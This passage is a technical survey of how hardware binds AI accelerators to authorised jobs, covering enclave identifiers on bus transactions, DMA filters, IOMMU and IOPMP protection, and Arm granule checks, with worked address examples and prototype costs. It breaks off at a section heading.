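# Binding AI accelerators to authorised jobs in hardware

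## What an accelerator job is and what it means to bind one

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly the multiplication of large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and phones and embedded boards carry smaller accelerators. A general-purpose processor sends the accelerator work in jobs, each consisting of a few addresses, a few sizes and a signal to start. Workload binding means using hardware to restrict an accelerator to particular jobs. The restriction can limit the accelerator to one program, or to whatever somebody has approved. Cloud customers want binding to keep their data from the company that runs the servers. Some proposals for governing AI would use it to stop a chip's owner from using the chip without permission.

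### One matrix multiplication

Throughout its layers, a language model multiplies a matrix of inputs with M rows and K columns by a matrix of weights with K rows and N columns. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes an accelerator that does only this multiplication, on a chip that also holds an ordinary processor.

To compute the product, a program calls a driver (the software that operates the device), which performs 12 writes. Six give the memory addresses of the inputs, the weights and the space for the result, with two writes per address because each write holds only 32 bits. Three give M, N and K. Two set control options, which here let the device signal that it has finished, and the final write sets the start bit. The whole job takes up 96 bytes when stored as a list of registers and values.

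These look to the processor like writes to memory. A bus, the wiring that joins processor, memory and devices, carries each one as a separate request, or bus transaction, from an initiator to a target. Some address ranges on the bus lead to a device's registers instead of to memory, which is called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). *CURE* (Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues, 2020), which presents a design for protecting programs and devices, explains that MMIO suits commands but is a poor way to move bulk data, because the processor would have to copy everything itself. Accelerators are therefore often initiators too, and use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without the processor's help.

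A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones, but a device's DMA requests bypass that translation. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, devices in some simple systems use physical addresses directly, while in many others an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) between the device and memory translates the device's addresses using its own table. The device cannot reach an address that has no entry in the table, so the IOMMU also limits which memory the device can access.

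Once the start bit arrives, the accelerator fetches inputs and weights by DMA, multiplies them and writes M × N results to the output address. It then sets a done bit and raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and attend to the device. In AMD's *S_AXILITE Control Register Map*, which covers the type of accelerator El-Hadedy used, start, done and idle are neighbouring bits of one register. NVDLA, a fixed-function engine for deep learning, works in the same way. Its *Integrator's Manual* shows commands arriving over one interface, data moving through two others, and an interrupt at the end. El-Hadedy's test model has 30 layers with seven multiplications in each, so each run sends the accelerator 210 such jobs.

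### What the device does not check

Each of the 12 writes crosses the bus separately, and the accelerator accepts each one independently. Each register holds the last value written to it. When the start bit arrives, the accelerator runs on whatever the registers contain, whether one program wrote all 12 values or two programs wrote six each. The registers don't record who sent a write or which writes belong together, so the job exists as a unit only in the driver's code.

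Small changes to a job can do damage. If M is 4, K and N are both 512, and every number takes one byte, the device reads 2,048 bytes of inputs and 262,144 bytes of weights, and writes 2,048 bytes of results. If somebody then changes one register so that N is 1,024, the device writes 4,096 bytes, and the second half overwrites whatever was stored after the result buffer. Changing the output address sends the entire result to the wrong place. Resending an old job unchanged repeats work that may have been approved only once.

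DMA can also let a program read memory that the processor forbids it to read. If the program can write to the accelerator's registers, it can enter the address of a forbidden page as the address of its inputs, and the accelerator will fetch that page. The request on the bus identifies the accelerator but not the program that caused it. An IOMMU protects memory only to the extent that its table is correct, and the operating system normally writes that table.

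### Enclaves and attestation

Exclusive use of an accelerator gives an ordinary program little protection, because the operating system can read and alter the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware-backed isolation that protects a program even when the operating system is hostile. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) surveys 31 such designs and finds no single accepted definition of a TEE. Manufacturers each have their own name for the protected unit, but the general word is enclave. An enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, is called a confidential virtual machine.

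A small piece of trusted software usually manages the enclaves. In CURE this is the security monitor, part of the firmware that the processor verifies when it boots. To set up an enclave, the monitor reserves physical memory for it, checks the provider's signature on its code, and then assigns any other resources listed in its configuration file, which can include an accelerator. The monitor is part of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

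A remote customer cannot see any of this and has to rely on attestation. Trusted code computes a fingerprint of the enclave's initial memory, and the platform signs a report containing it. The customer then compares the fingerprint with the expected value. The fingerprint covers only the enclave's initial state. This matters for binding because the fingerprint cannot identify the jobs that the enclave later sends to an accelerator.

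Work in this field was late to cover devices, and most of the designs that Schneider and colleagues surveyed gave enclaves no protected way to reach one. Interrupts need protection, as registers and memory do, because a program that acts on a forged completion signal may read a half-written result. *Ringmaster* (2026), a system for enclaves that must meet deadlines, lists both secure interrupt delivery and control over MMIO among its hardware requirements.

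### Two properties that come apart

Workload binding covers two properties, and the literature does not always keep them separate.

*Exclusive assignment* means only one protected program can command the accelerator, and the accelerator can reach only that program's memory. *Job authorisation* means the accelerator starts a job only if a named authority has approved it.

CURE can provide exclusive assignment. Its security monitor gives an accelerator to one enclave and blocks access by everything else, including the operating system. But it does not check whether the enclave's jobs are authorised. The hardware does not stop the enclave from sending the matrix job twice, sending it with the wrong N, or using it as one step in training a model that a regulator has forbidden.

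In WADJET, the reverse case, a separate authority approves each job as a whole, and a gate in front of the accelerator releases only approved jobs. But the guarantee doesn't cover the contents of memory. The approval fixes the address from which the accelerator reads its weights, while untrusted software fills the buffer at that address. That software can put different weights there, or read the result afterwards, and the job still counts as approved. The authority therefore can't establish which model is running from the approval alone. El-Hadedy acknowledges that WADJET leaves data protection to other schemes, and suggests adding an existing one where the contents matter.

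### Who might break the binding

Designs differ at least as much in the attacker they assume as in their circuits. Four attackers recur.

The standard attacker is a compromised operating system. Bahmani and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all software except the small trusted part, can start its own enclaves, and can use devices to attack memory through DMA. *SoK*, the survey of 51 accelerator TEEs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, adds that such an attacker can replay, drop or reorder tasks. Both properties are at risk here. Exclusive assignment keeps the operating system away from the registers, which is enough if it has no legitimate need to use them. El-Hadedy considers the case where it does need them. The misbehaving software is the accelerator's own operator and is entitled to use the bus, so the only useful check left is whether the particular job was approved. Neither design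 tries to stop the attacker from refusing to run anything.

The assumption is not universal. *CAPIO* (2025) trusts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and guards against an application that has direct access to some device registers and might use that access to reset the device or change its DMA settings. This protection fails if the kernel itself is compromised.

The cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs customers' virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes the obvious attack, in which the hypervisor programs a device to read or write a customer's private memory by DMA. AMD's hardware blocks this by checking page ownership at the IOMMU and refusing the request if the page is private to a customer. The attack mainly threatens exclusive assignment, but it also threatens job authorisation if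 the customer is the authority and expects each job to run once and in order. The operator's staff also have physical access to the machines, and access rules do not stop someone from probing the wiring. According to Schneider and colleagues, only a cryptographically protected path between enclave and device withstands such probing.

Another tenant or a malicious device has less power and mainly threatens exclusive assignment. A tenant who shares the accelerator can run a task alongside the victim's and try to reach the victim's data through altered page tables. A device with exploitable firmware, such as a network card, can issue its own DMA requests. Neither attack requires submitting a job in the victim's name. These attackers threaten job authorisation only indirectly, when approved commands wait in unprotected memory before the accelerator reads them.

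When the attacker is the chip's owner, the person whose work runs on the accelerator is the adversary and has physical possession of the chip. With the other three attackers, that person is the one to protect. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) plans mainly for a clandestine project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and more ambitiously for a state. He proposes a chip that stops working without fresh licences from an outside party. The owner attacks job authorisation, or the coarser permission to use the chip at all, but has little reason to attack exclusive assignment. Exclusive assignment may even help the owner, since an enclave that keeps out the cloud operator also keeps out an inspector.

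Protection against the first three attackers does not extend to the fourth. CURE and WADJET both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. *Tessera* (2026), which protects model weights on accelerators in edge devices, assumes the attacker can probe memory chips and their wiring, but it treats everything inside the processor chip as trusted. Schneider and colleagues found no TEE that defends against somebody who strips the layers off a chip or disturbs its voltage to cause errors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND report for the claim that the existing protections on data-centre GPUs were designed for clouds with many tenants and do not shield the GPU's own operation from physical attack. A governance proposal that relies on confidential-computing features to protect against the chip's owner is using them for a purpose their makers did not design them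 for.

### On the chip or on a card

The available checks also depend on where the accelerator sits. Server GPUs are usually separate cards with their own memory, connected to the processor by a PCI Express link. In phones and embedded boards, the accelerator commonly shares both a chip and main memory with the processor.

A card's private memory gives some protection because the host's operating system cannot read it as easily as it reads main memory. But data still has to cross the link, where somebody with physical access can tap it, and a filter on the processor's side cannot separate two tasks inside the card. Designers have therefore moved the checks to the accelerator's side. Of the 34 designs for separate accelerators that Wang and colleagues classified, 26 control access there and only one relies on the processor's firmware. Of the 17 designs for integrated accelerators, 11 use firmware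 and six use checks at the accelerator. The difference is partly commercial, because cloud servers mostly have Intel or AMD processors, whose firmware an outside designer cannot change. Designers on Arm and RISC-V platforms can change the firmware more often.

An integrated accelerator is more exposed in one respect, because a running job's inputs, weights and results are in the same memory as the operating system's data, and an ordinary read instruction can fetch them unless something blocks it. However, the register writes and DMA requests all travel over wiring on one chip, where a filter controlled by the security monitor can allow or refuse each one. To do this for several enclaves at once, the filter needs every request to carry a tag identifying the enclave it belongs to.

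## Putting an enclave identifier on every bus transaction

In CURE, that tag is a four-bit number called the enclave identifier. Bahmani and colleagues built their prototype on RISC-V, an open instruction set with processors that outsiders can modify. They changed the cores, the bus, and the logic in front of memory and devices, but the accelerator itself needs no change.

### Who may write the identifier

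Each core has an extra register, eid, which holds the identifier of whatever the core is running. When the security monitor sets up an enclave, it picks an unused identifier. It writes that identifier to eid each time a core enters the enclave and replaces it when the core leaves. After the enclave shuts down, another can reuse its identifier. Identifiers are four bits long, so there are 16 of them. The operating system always has 0, the ordinary firmware 14 and the security monitor 15, which leaves 1 to 13 for enclaves.

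The scheme depends on protecting the eid register. Ordinary firmware is difficult to keep out because it runs at the same privilege level as the monitor, so a privilege check cannot distinguish them, and it may contain bugs that an attacker can exploit. CURE's cores therefore accept a write to eid only while eid already holds 15. The hardware sets eid to 15 when a core switches to the highest privilege level and begins executing at the monitor's entry point. The same rule protects the register that holds the entry point's address, because firmware could otherwise replace that address with one in its own code and run with eid set to 15.

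### How the identifier travels

The core attaches the value of eid to every memory request it issues. AXI, the most common standard for on-chip buses, has optional user-defined signals that can carry this value, so the protocol doesn't need to change. The prototype uses TileLink instead, and Bahmani and colleagues added a four-bit signal to the two channels that carry requests from initiators to targets.

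A core also issues requests that the program's instructions don't specify. For example, the page table walker, a unit that translates virtual addresses, reads the page tables from memory. An enclave with its own kernel controls its own page tables, so it could write an entry that makes the walker read memory belonging to other software. In CURE, the walker's reads also carry the enclave's identifier, so the bus filter blocks unauthorised reads as it does any other unauthorised request.

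### What the filters compare

An arbiter in front of main memory decides which request goes next. CURE adds 15 registers to the arbiter, one each for the 13 enclaves, the monitor and the firmware. Each register defines a region of memory. An enclave can reach only its own region. The operating system can reach everything outside the 15 regions, and the firmware can reach its own region plus the operating system's. The monitor's requests pass unchecked.

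A similar arbiter controls access to the devices, using two registers for each. One specifies the addresses of the device's control registers. The other is a 32-bit map, enough for separate read and write permissions for each of the 16 identifiers.

For DMA, the port where a device joins the bus checks only the address, against a register that defines the memory the device may reach. The port needs no identifier because it is wired to one device, and that device works for one enclave at a time. When the monitor gives the device to another enclave, it rewrites the port's register. Bahmani and colleagues considered checking DMA at the memory arbiter instead, but rejected the idea because every device would then need an identifier and the arbiter would need more logic to compare it.

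These comparisons run while the bus is choosing the next request, so they add no delay. When a check fails, the bus redirects the request to an unused block of memory filled with zeros and replaces any data with zeros, so a forbidden read returns zeros and a forbidden write changes nothing. The bus also raises an interrupt, which the monitor handles. The filters' registers are also memory-mapped, and at boot the monitor assigns their addresses to identifier 15.

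A cache could bypass the memory arbiter's access check by answering a request from its own copy. CURE's shared cache therefore stores the owner's identifier with each line, and a request finds the line only if both the address and the identifier match.

### A worked example

CURE defines a region by a base and a mask, both 32 bits long. In the usual convention, the mask has a 1 in every bit position where the address must equal the base, and the test is

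(address AND mask) = base.

This makes the comparison simple, but a region's size must be a power of two and its base must be a multiple of that size.

Suppose the operating system has identifier 0, two enclaves have identifiers 1 and 2, and enclave 1 has the accelerator. Enclave 1 keeps its code in the lower half of its memory and its matrices in the upper half, and the monitor allows DMA access only to the upper half. The values below are illustrative, and addresses are in hexadecimal.

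| Filter | Base | Mask | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory arbiter, enclave 1 | 0x90000000 | 0xFF000000 | 16 MB, up to 0x90FFFFFF |
| Memory arbiter, enclave 2 | 0x91000000 | 0xFF000000 | 16 MB, up to 0x91FFFFFF |
| Device arbiter, accelerator | 0x40000000 | 0xFFFFF000 | 4 KB of control registers; identifier 1 may read and write, no other enclave or the operating system may |
| DMA port, accelerator | 0x90800000 | 0xFF800000 | 8 MB, up to 0x90FFFFFF |

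When enclave 1 writes the start bit at 0x40000000, the write goes through because the masked address equals the accelerator's base and identifier 1 has write permission.

The operating system writes a new output address to the register at 0x40000010. Masking gives 0x40000000, the accelerator's address again. The write carries identifier 0, which has no permission, so the filter blocks it. The operating system's privilege level makes no difference because the arbiter compares only identifiers.

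Enclave 2 reads 0x90A00000, where enclave 1's weights are stored. The memory arbiter applies enclave 2's mask to this address and gets 0x90000000. This doesn't match enclave 2's base, 0x91000000, so the read returns zeros.

*The accelerator writes its result by DMA.* The result buffer fills the last 2,048 bytes of enclave 1's memory, starting at 0x90FFF800. As in the earlier example, enclave 1 has mistakenly set N to 1,024 instead of 512, so the device writes 4,096 bytes. The first half passes because its addresses, masked with 0xFF800000, all give enclave 1's base, 0x90800000. The next byte would go to 0x91000000, the first byte of enclave 2. Masking leaves that address unchanged, so it doesn't match the base and the port blocks the rest of the write.

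The port protects enclave 2 here, but it doesn't protect enclave 1 from its own mistakes. If the buffer had started 4 KB lower, all 4,096 bytes would have fallen inside the permitted range, and the second half would have overwritten enclave 1's own data. The port checks only whether addresses fall within a range and isn't given the intended size of the job.

### Why the driver moves into the enclave

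Once the filter blocks identifier 0 from the accelerator's registers, the driver in the ordinary operating system stops working. The monitor could open the registers to identifier 0 again, but then the operating system could start jobs and change addresses as before. The enclave's data would also pass through the operating system's driver. The enclave could protect the data by encrypting it, but an accelerator that multiplies matrices needs them unencrypted.

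CURE's light type of enclave holds a single program and leaves drivers to the operating system. Bahmani and colleagues say this type cannot protect services that use GPUs or sensors. An accelerator needs the heavier kernel-space enclave, which has its own kernel and drivers. To start one, the ordinary Linux system first unloads its driver for the device. The monitor then verifies the enclave, Linux gives up one or more cores, and the monitor boots the enclave's kernel on them. During the run, external interrupts go to the monitor first, so the operating system doesn't control delivery of the accelerator's completion signal.

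The drawback is that there is a lot more code inside the protected boundary. The prototype's monitor has 3,130 lines, most of them cryptography, while the enclave runs a full Linux kernel. CURE doesn't protect an enclave from bugs in its own code, which now includes the accelerator's driver.

### What the prototype cost

Bahmani and colleagues measured the added logic on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, by counting lookup tables, the chip's basic logic blocks. The baseline, with two cores and no shared cache, used 61,097 lookup tables.

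| Addition | Lookup tables | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the identifier on the bus | 211 | 0.4% |
| Memory arbiter | 5,276 | 8.6% |
| Each device with control registers | 248 | 0.4% |
| Each DMA device | 112 | 0.2% |

An accelerator with both control registers and DMA therefore requires 360 extra lookup tables, about 0.6% of the baseline. Memory protection accounts for most of the overhead, but any chip that isolates enclaves needs it anyway.

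On standard processor benchmarks, programs in kernel-space enclaves ran 15.33% slower on average than ordinary processes, and programs in the lighter enclaves ran 19.70% slower. The filters add no delay, so this slowdown comes from managing the enclaves. Setting up a kernel-space enclave took 414 milliseconds, more than half of it spent verifying the enclave's code, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for an ordinary process. Teardown took 104 milliseconds, about half of it spent clearing memory. These fixed delays matter less the longer an enclave runs. In a separate test that kept one or two cores busy, kernel-space enclaves were 0.9% slower on average.

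None of these tests used an accelerator, and the 15.33% figure is a poor guide to how a neural network that spends most of its time on matrix multiplication would perform. Half a second of setup and teardown is negligible for a model that stays loaded for hours, but a service that started a new enclave for every short request would spend much of its time on setup and teardown.

The prototype has other limits. Each DMA device has one owner at a time, because its port has one register. The device can reach main memory but not other devices, so two accelerators can't exchange data directly. Allowing this would take more registers at the port. Each enclave has a single continuous memory region, and to share a buffer with the operating system, the monitor has to reassign the buffer back and forth between them. Bahmani and colleagues exclude physical attacks and also assume that the hardware is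 correct.

### One bit, four bits, or more

Arm's TrustZone, an older and much more widespread design, does the same with a single bit that marks each transaction as secure or non-secure. Only the secure side can configure the controllers that restrict chosen memory and devices to secure transactions. This can keep the ordinary operating system from accessing an accelerator. But every program on the secure side has the same mark, so the bus cannot reserve the accelerator for one of them. Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues, in *HECTOR-V*, add that one malicious program there can endanger the rest, which is why manufacturers allow only preselected programs.

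HECTOR-V runs protected programs on a small, separate secure processor and splits the identifier into three parts. One bit identifies the processor, four bits identify the program, and ten bits form a finer-grained "peripheral identifier". The processor's bit is fixed in its bus interface, where software cannot change it. A hardware scheduler sets the program number on the secure processor. The main processor sets its own program number, so if its operating system is hostile, only the fixed bit can be trusted.

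A wrapper in front of each device stores one identifier and accepts only requests that match it. It also routes the device's interrupt to the processor that currently holds the device. A program requests a device from a security monitor, which in HECTOR-V is a circuit. The monitor checks that the device is free and that the program is on the device's list, then writes the program's identifier into the wrapper over a separate bus. The request takes 188 clock cycles on average. The wrapper uses only 43 lookup tables and the monitor 446, though both counts come from a different chip than CURE's.

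The secure processor fills the ten extra bits with a compressed value that depends on the path the program has taken through its own code. If the wrapper expects one function's value, it rejects requests from anywhere else in the same program. Nasahl and colleagues used this to guard stored keys. In an accelerator, it would make it hard for a bug elsewhere in the enclave to write to the start register. But ten bits allow only 1,024 values, so two unrelated points in a program can share a value.

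WorldGuard, from the RISC-V processor designer SiFive, is the most likely of these designs to reach ordinary products beyond Arm's. SiFive calls each isolated context a world. Markers attach a world identifier to requests from processors and other initiators, and checkers in front of memory and devices compare it with their rules. An accelerator's DMA requests can therefore carry an identifier all the way to memory, whereas CURE relies on the port. WorldGuard supports up to 32 worlds and extends the rules to debug interfaces, which an attacker could otherwise use to get around the filters. A chip can also run with just two worlds, which reproduces the TrustZone arrangement.

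Shu (2026), in *exec*, a patch for the QEMU emulator, describes the identifier as a five-bit value, enough to distinguish 32 worlds, that usually travels on AXI's user-defined signals. The later June 2026 version of *dt-bindings*, a set of hardware descriptions proposed for Linux, permits between 2 and 64 worlds. *RISC-V Needs Secure “Wheels”* (2024) argues that WorldGuard works poorly with RISC-V's support for virtual machines and has too few worlds for future vehicles, and proposes up to 128.

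WorldGuard is still being standardised. RISC-V International's *Worldguard* describes a plan to ratify a specification but doesn't announce a ratified one. The processor part is now called RISC-V Worlds, and in *Add RISC-V Worlds ISA support to OpenSBI*, Lin wrote patches for a widely used RISC-V firmware against a release of 14 April 2026. Lin's *dt-bindings* patches (2026) already called Worlds a standard extension in July, but they refer readers to an archived proposal for the checker. *WorldGuard Support in OpenSBI* (2026) reports a complete implementation in which the firmware reprograms a core's world when it switches between protected domains, much as CURE's monitor rewrites eid. Its tests ran on the QEMU emulator, so they show that the software works but not that any chip enforces the rules.

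Lin's patches lock the register that holds the firmware's own world identifier, so that later code can't change it. But Lin notes that the firmware has no way to check that this is the value originally set by the root of trust, the chip's most trusted component, or to restore that value.

More identifiers let more programs that distrust each other run at the same time. They don't make any one program safer, and they don't raise the number of enclaves a machine can run over its lifetime, which is already unlimited because identifiers are reused. They also require more logic. CURE's memory arbiter uses roughly 350 lookup tables per region, so 128 regions built the same way would take about 45,000, nearly three-quarters of the baseline chip. A designer could avoid most of that by comparing a few regions at a time, but this would add some delay.

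### Filters outside the core

A filter can also sit at the initiator. *AKER* (2021) wraps each initiator in a small module that checks its read and write requests against a policy set by a hardware root of trust. Because each wrapper serves only one initiator, it needs no identifier, as at CURE's DMA port. It also blocks a bad request before it reaches the bus. However, every initiator needs its own copy of the rules. CURE puts its processor checks on the memory side to avoid repeating the logic for every core. A wrapper around a core also cannot distinguish two programs on that core unless something changes the policy each time the core switches between them.

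CURE's filters also depend on the core to attach the right number and to keep one program's data away from the next, and complex processors have repeatedly failed at the second task. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids relying on the core for either task. Its chip consists of tiles, each with a core, an accelerator or a block of memory, and each tile connects to the on-chip network through a communication unit. A tile holds only one enclave at a time, so the tile's number can identify the enclave, and software on the core doesn't have to maintain it.

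The receiving tile's unit checks each request using 16 registers, each of which holds an address range and the number of the tile that owns it. A request to a protected range passes only if it comes from an owner. To bind an accelerator, an enclave obtains access to the accelerator's tile, locks it, and has the root of trust reserve part of the accelerator's internal memory. After that, even the kernel cannot redirect the connection. If the kernel proposes a change to one of a locked tile's channels, that channel freezes until the enclave inside accepts the new setting. Asmussen and colleagues criticise CURE and HECTOR-V because their security monitors can still rearrange a device's connections while an enclave is using them.

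TeeM3 also addresses a problem shared by every design that reuses identifiers. If the kernel resets a tile and loads a different program there, the new program has the old tile number, and the old program's partners might keep sending secrets to it. Each tile therefore has a counter that increases at every reset, and a channel works only if the counter value stored with it matches the tile's current value. CURE has no such counter and depends on the monitor to clear every permission attached to an identifier before issuing that identifier again.

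In the worst case that Asmussen and colleagues tested, with all 16 ranges in use, access to main memory slowed by less than 1.5%. Access to another tile's fast internal memory slowed by up to 20%, because that access takes only one cycle, leaving no time to hide the check's delay. They also ran jobs on two accelerators, one for encryption and one for hashing, and protection added less than 5% to the total time, mostly for setup and teardown. That figure excludes the time to clear memory afterwards, and neither device resembles a neural-network accelerator, but these tests still provide more evidence about accelerators than CURE does.

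By their count, TeeM3's trusted hardware takes 39,000 lookup tables and CURE's takes 97,500, nearly all of them for the two processor cores. They warn against reading too much into such comparisons, and TeeM3's total excludes the core that an enclave runs on. The larger drawback is that each enclave occupies a whole tile, because if two shared one, the network could not identify which one had sent a request.

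### Faulty filters and borrowed identities

All of these designs assume that the filter itself works, but such hardware has a poor record. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of security weaknesses, publishes a list of the most important ones in hardware. Access control accounted for 5 of the 12 entries in 2021, according to Restuccia, Meza and colleagues (2022), who developed AKER, and 5 of the 11 in 2025, according to Kastner Research Group's *Bastion*. Zonta-Roudes, Meza and colleagues report in *eXpect* that components that break the AXI bus rules can exploit faults in a chip's AXI logic to bypass its security mechanisms. New firmware sometimes fixes an access-control flaw, but Restuccia and colleagues point out that the manufacturer may have to disable a feature or make the chip again. In *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees*,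 Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues conclude that designers need exhaustive mathematical checks, because people keep finding new holes in systems that had passed the usual checks.

Even a faultless filter makes the wrong decision when a request carries the wrong identity. This can happen when a trusted component uses its own identity to forward a request from a less trusted source. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

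CURE had this problem in the cores' private caches, which can hold a write and send it to memory later. A malicious enclave could fill the cache with writes to memory it doesn't own and then cause a switch to the monitor. If eid changed to 15 before the cache sent those writes, they would go out under the monitor's identifier, and the memory arbiter lets everything from the monitor through. Bahmani and colleagues changed the core to empty the cache before eid changes, so the writes leave under the enclave's own identifier and the arbiter blocks them.

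A bridge between two buses can cause the same problem. The bridge receives a request from one bus and reissues it on the other, often in a different protocol. Backslash Security's *Improper Access Control in Fabric Bridge*, a copy of an entry in MITRE's catalogue, says that the bridge must preserve a transaction's access rights when it does this. If the bridge replaces the enclave identifier with its own, a filter behind it gives every program the bridge's permissions. An accelerator behind such a bridge would accept commands from any program whose requests the bridge forwards.

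Trusted software needs the same care, and there are two ways to provide it. CURE's monitor validates its inputs. For example, when the operating system proposes a new page-table entry for one of the lighter enclaves, the monitor verifies the entry before installing it. TeeM3 limits what the trusted component can access. Its hashing accelerator sits on the root of trust's own tile, and an application must set up a channel to the particular data before using the accelerator. Limiting access seems safer, since a forgotten check then causes less damage.

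An accelerator is by design a deputy for the programs that use it, because its DMA requests carry its own identity regardless of which program set the address. CURE can allow this as long as the device has one owner and its port allows access only to that owner's memory. If two enclaves shared the device, a single address range would have to cover both enclaves' memory, and either could use the accelerator to access the other's data. To separate them, the accelerator would have to mark each DMA request with the enclave whose job caused it, and the check would need a separate set of permitted addresses for each mark. An IOMMU can provide these separate sets.

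## Limiting the memory an accelerator can reach by itself

An authorised program with exclusive control of an accelerator's registers can still give it any address, and the accelerator will read or write there. The program can therefore damage another job's data, even by accident. In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) ran a standard set of 19 accelerator programs and found that particular input data made most of them overflow their buffers. In some cases this happened because a loop limit supplied by the user was larger than the array.

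Two stray writes show how the available checks differ. The first is the overrun from the earlier example, in which N is too large and the accelerator writes past the end of enclave 1's result buffer into enclave 2, at 0x91000000. The second is a misplaced write, in which a wrong output address sends some data to 0x90FFF400, just below the buffer, where enclave 1 keeps the result of a different job. CURE's range register at the DMA port blocks the overrun but allows the misplaced write, because both jobs' data lie within the one permitted range.

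### Translation in the IOMMU

Each DMA request that reaches an IOMMU carries a number identifying the device, which the IOMMU uses to find that device's page table in main memory. The operating system writes this table, or the hypervisor does on a machine that runs virtual machines. Each entry covers one page, usually 4,096 bytes, and gives the page's physical address and whether the device may read it, write it or both. Reading the table from main memory is slow, so the IOMMU keeps recently used entries in a cache called the IOTLB.

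For simplicity, this example assumes that the table translates every address to itself. The overrun fails because the table has no entry for the page at 0x91000000. The misplaced write succeeds because 0x90FFF400 is on the same page as the result buffer, and one entry covers the whole page.

The IOMMU can separate two jobs on one device only if the device labels their requests with different numbers, because requests with the same number use the same table. Some devices can appear as several virtual devices, each with its own number, and the IOMMU can then give each one a separate table.

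Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *sIOPMP*, measured how much an IOMMU slowed a 100-gigabit network card on an Intel server. In its strict setting, the IOMMU reduced network bandwidth by 25% to 38% with one processor core and by 20% to 27% with several. The loss came from clearing IOTLB entries each time the driver withdrew a page from the card, which a network driver does constantly. An accelerator that serves one model can keep the same weights mapped for hours, and Feng and colleagues rate the strict setting as good for a single device with fixed mappings. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how much the IOMMU would slow a neural network that stays loaded.

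### Regions that a security monitor sets

RISC-V has a simpler alternative called IOPMP (input/output physical memory protection). It checks each physical address against a list of regions in on-chip registers and does not translate addresses. A security monitor, rather than the operating system, can control those registers.

Every initiator has a source number. When a request arrives, the checker looks up in a table which memory domains belong to its source. A memory domain is a group of regions, such as a network card's receive buffer, send buffer and control registers. The checker then compares the request's address with the regions in those domains, in a fixed order of priority. The first region that contains the address determines whether the request may read or write.

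For the matrix job, the monitor could define a read-only region for the inputs, another for the weights, and a writable region for the result. Regions can start and end inside a page, so both stray writes fail. The accelerator also can't overwrite its weights. However, El-Hadedy notes that this kind of check limits memory accesses without validating the commands the device receives. If software set N to 256 instead of 512, every access would stay within its region, and half of the result buffer would keep its old contents.

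IOPMP's weakness is its limited capacity. It supports 64 source numbers, and every extra region lengthens the chain of comparisons that the circuit must finish within a clock cycle. Cheng and colleagues add that comparing an address with many regions takes a lot of chip area and power, which may limit implementations to fewer than 20 regions. Feng and colleagues built a plain version on a test chip with a top speed of 60 MHz. It kept that speed with up to 128 regions but could not meet the chip's timing requirements with 1,024. This limit matters in practice because current DMA controllers can collect data from 512 or 1,024 separate buffers in one transfer.

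The sIOPMP design arranges the regions as a tree, comparing them in pairs and then comparing the winners, so 1,024 regions need about ten levels instead of a chain of 1,024. It also spreads the work over two or three clock cycles. Using the tree and three cycles, the test chip kept its full speed with more than 1,000 regions. The extra cycles hardly affect throughput because the bus can start the next request while the checker finishes the last one. In the least favourable test, a run of 64 reads took 1,575 cycles instead of 1,510. When two devices kept the bus busy, throughput fell from 5.18 to 5.08 bytes per cycle. The added logic made up 1.9% of the chip.

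sIOPMP also supports more devices than it has source numbers. The 63 busiest keep their rules in the hardware. The rules for the others stay in protected memory, and when such a device sends a request, the hardware interrupts the monitor, which loads them. Loading eight regions takes 341 processor cycles. This works well for devices that are mostly idle, but misjudging which ones are busy is expensive. In one test, a busy device that had to share the slow path with an occasional one lost 85% of its throughput.

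The monitor writes the regions on the enclave's behalf. When it creates an enclave, it records which memory and devices the enclave owns. When the enclave later requests a buffer to a device, the monitor can check that the enclave owns both the memory and the device. The monitor can also let the enclave's kernel control some low-priority regions, which avoids a call to the monitor for every buffer. The monitor's high-priority regions override these, so a faulty or hostile kernel can't use the low-priority ones to get around the monitor's rules.

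Like the IOMMU, sIOPMP separates jobs only by the number on the request. The IOPMP design gives each of a device's DMA channels its own source number, so jobs on different channels can have different memory regions, but jobs that share a channel can't.

sIOPMP cost less than 3% of network bandwidth, far below the figures for the IOMMU. The comparison is rough, since the IOMMU ran on a real server and sIOPMP in simulation. Feng and colleagues also included the NVDLA deep-learning engine among the devices for their simulated chip, but their application tests measured network traffic and a data cache, so the effect on a neural network remains unmeasured.

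### Arm's granule protection checks

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture divides memory into four worlds: normal, secure, realm and root. Confidential virtual machines run in the realm world, and the trusted monitor runs in the root world. A granule protection table records which world each 4 KB block of memory (a granule) belongs to, and only the monitor can change the table. The hardware checks memory requests against it at the processor cores and at the SMMU, Arm's version of the IOMMU.

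The SMMU translates the address in each DMA request, and the granule check then compares the request's world with the granule's. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the architecture by default treats every device's requests as coming from outside the secure and realm worlds. If enclaves 1 and 2 are confidential virtual machines, both stray writes therefore fail, but so does every legitimate read of the weights.

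Arm requires an accelerator on the same chip to have a granule check inside the device before it can access realm memory. Once the device has that access, the check no longer stops the overrun, because enclave 2's memory is also in the realm world. Only the translation tables separate one confidential virtual machine from another. The misplaced write also gets through, because the result buffer shares its granule with the other job's data. Granule checks therefore separate only the worlds, and the SMMU has to separate devices and jobs.

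Wang and colleagues also point out that the granule table can describe any number of granules but can't allow reading while forbidding writing. To make the weights read-only, a monitor has to rely on the translation tables for that too. The controller in Arm's older TrustZone can make this distinction, but only for a limited number of regions of at least 32 KB each.

### A separate limit for each buffer

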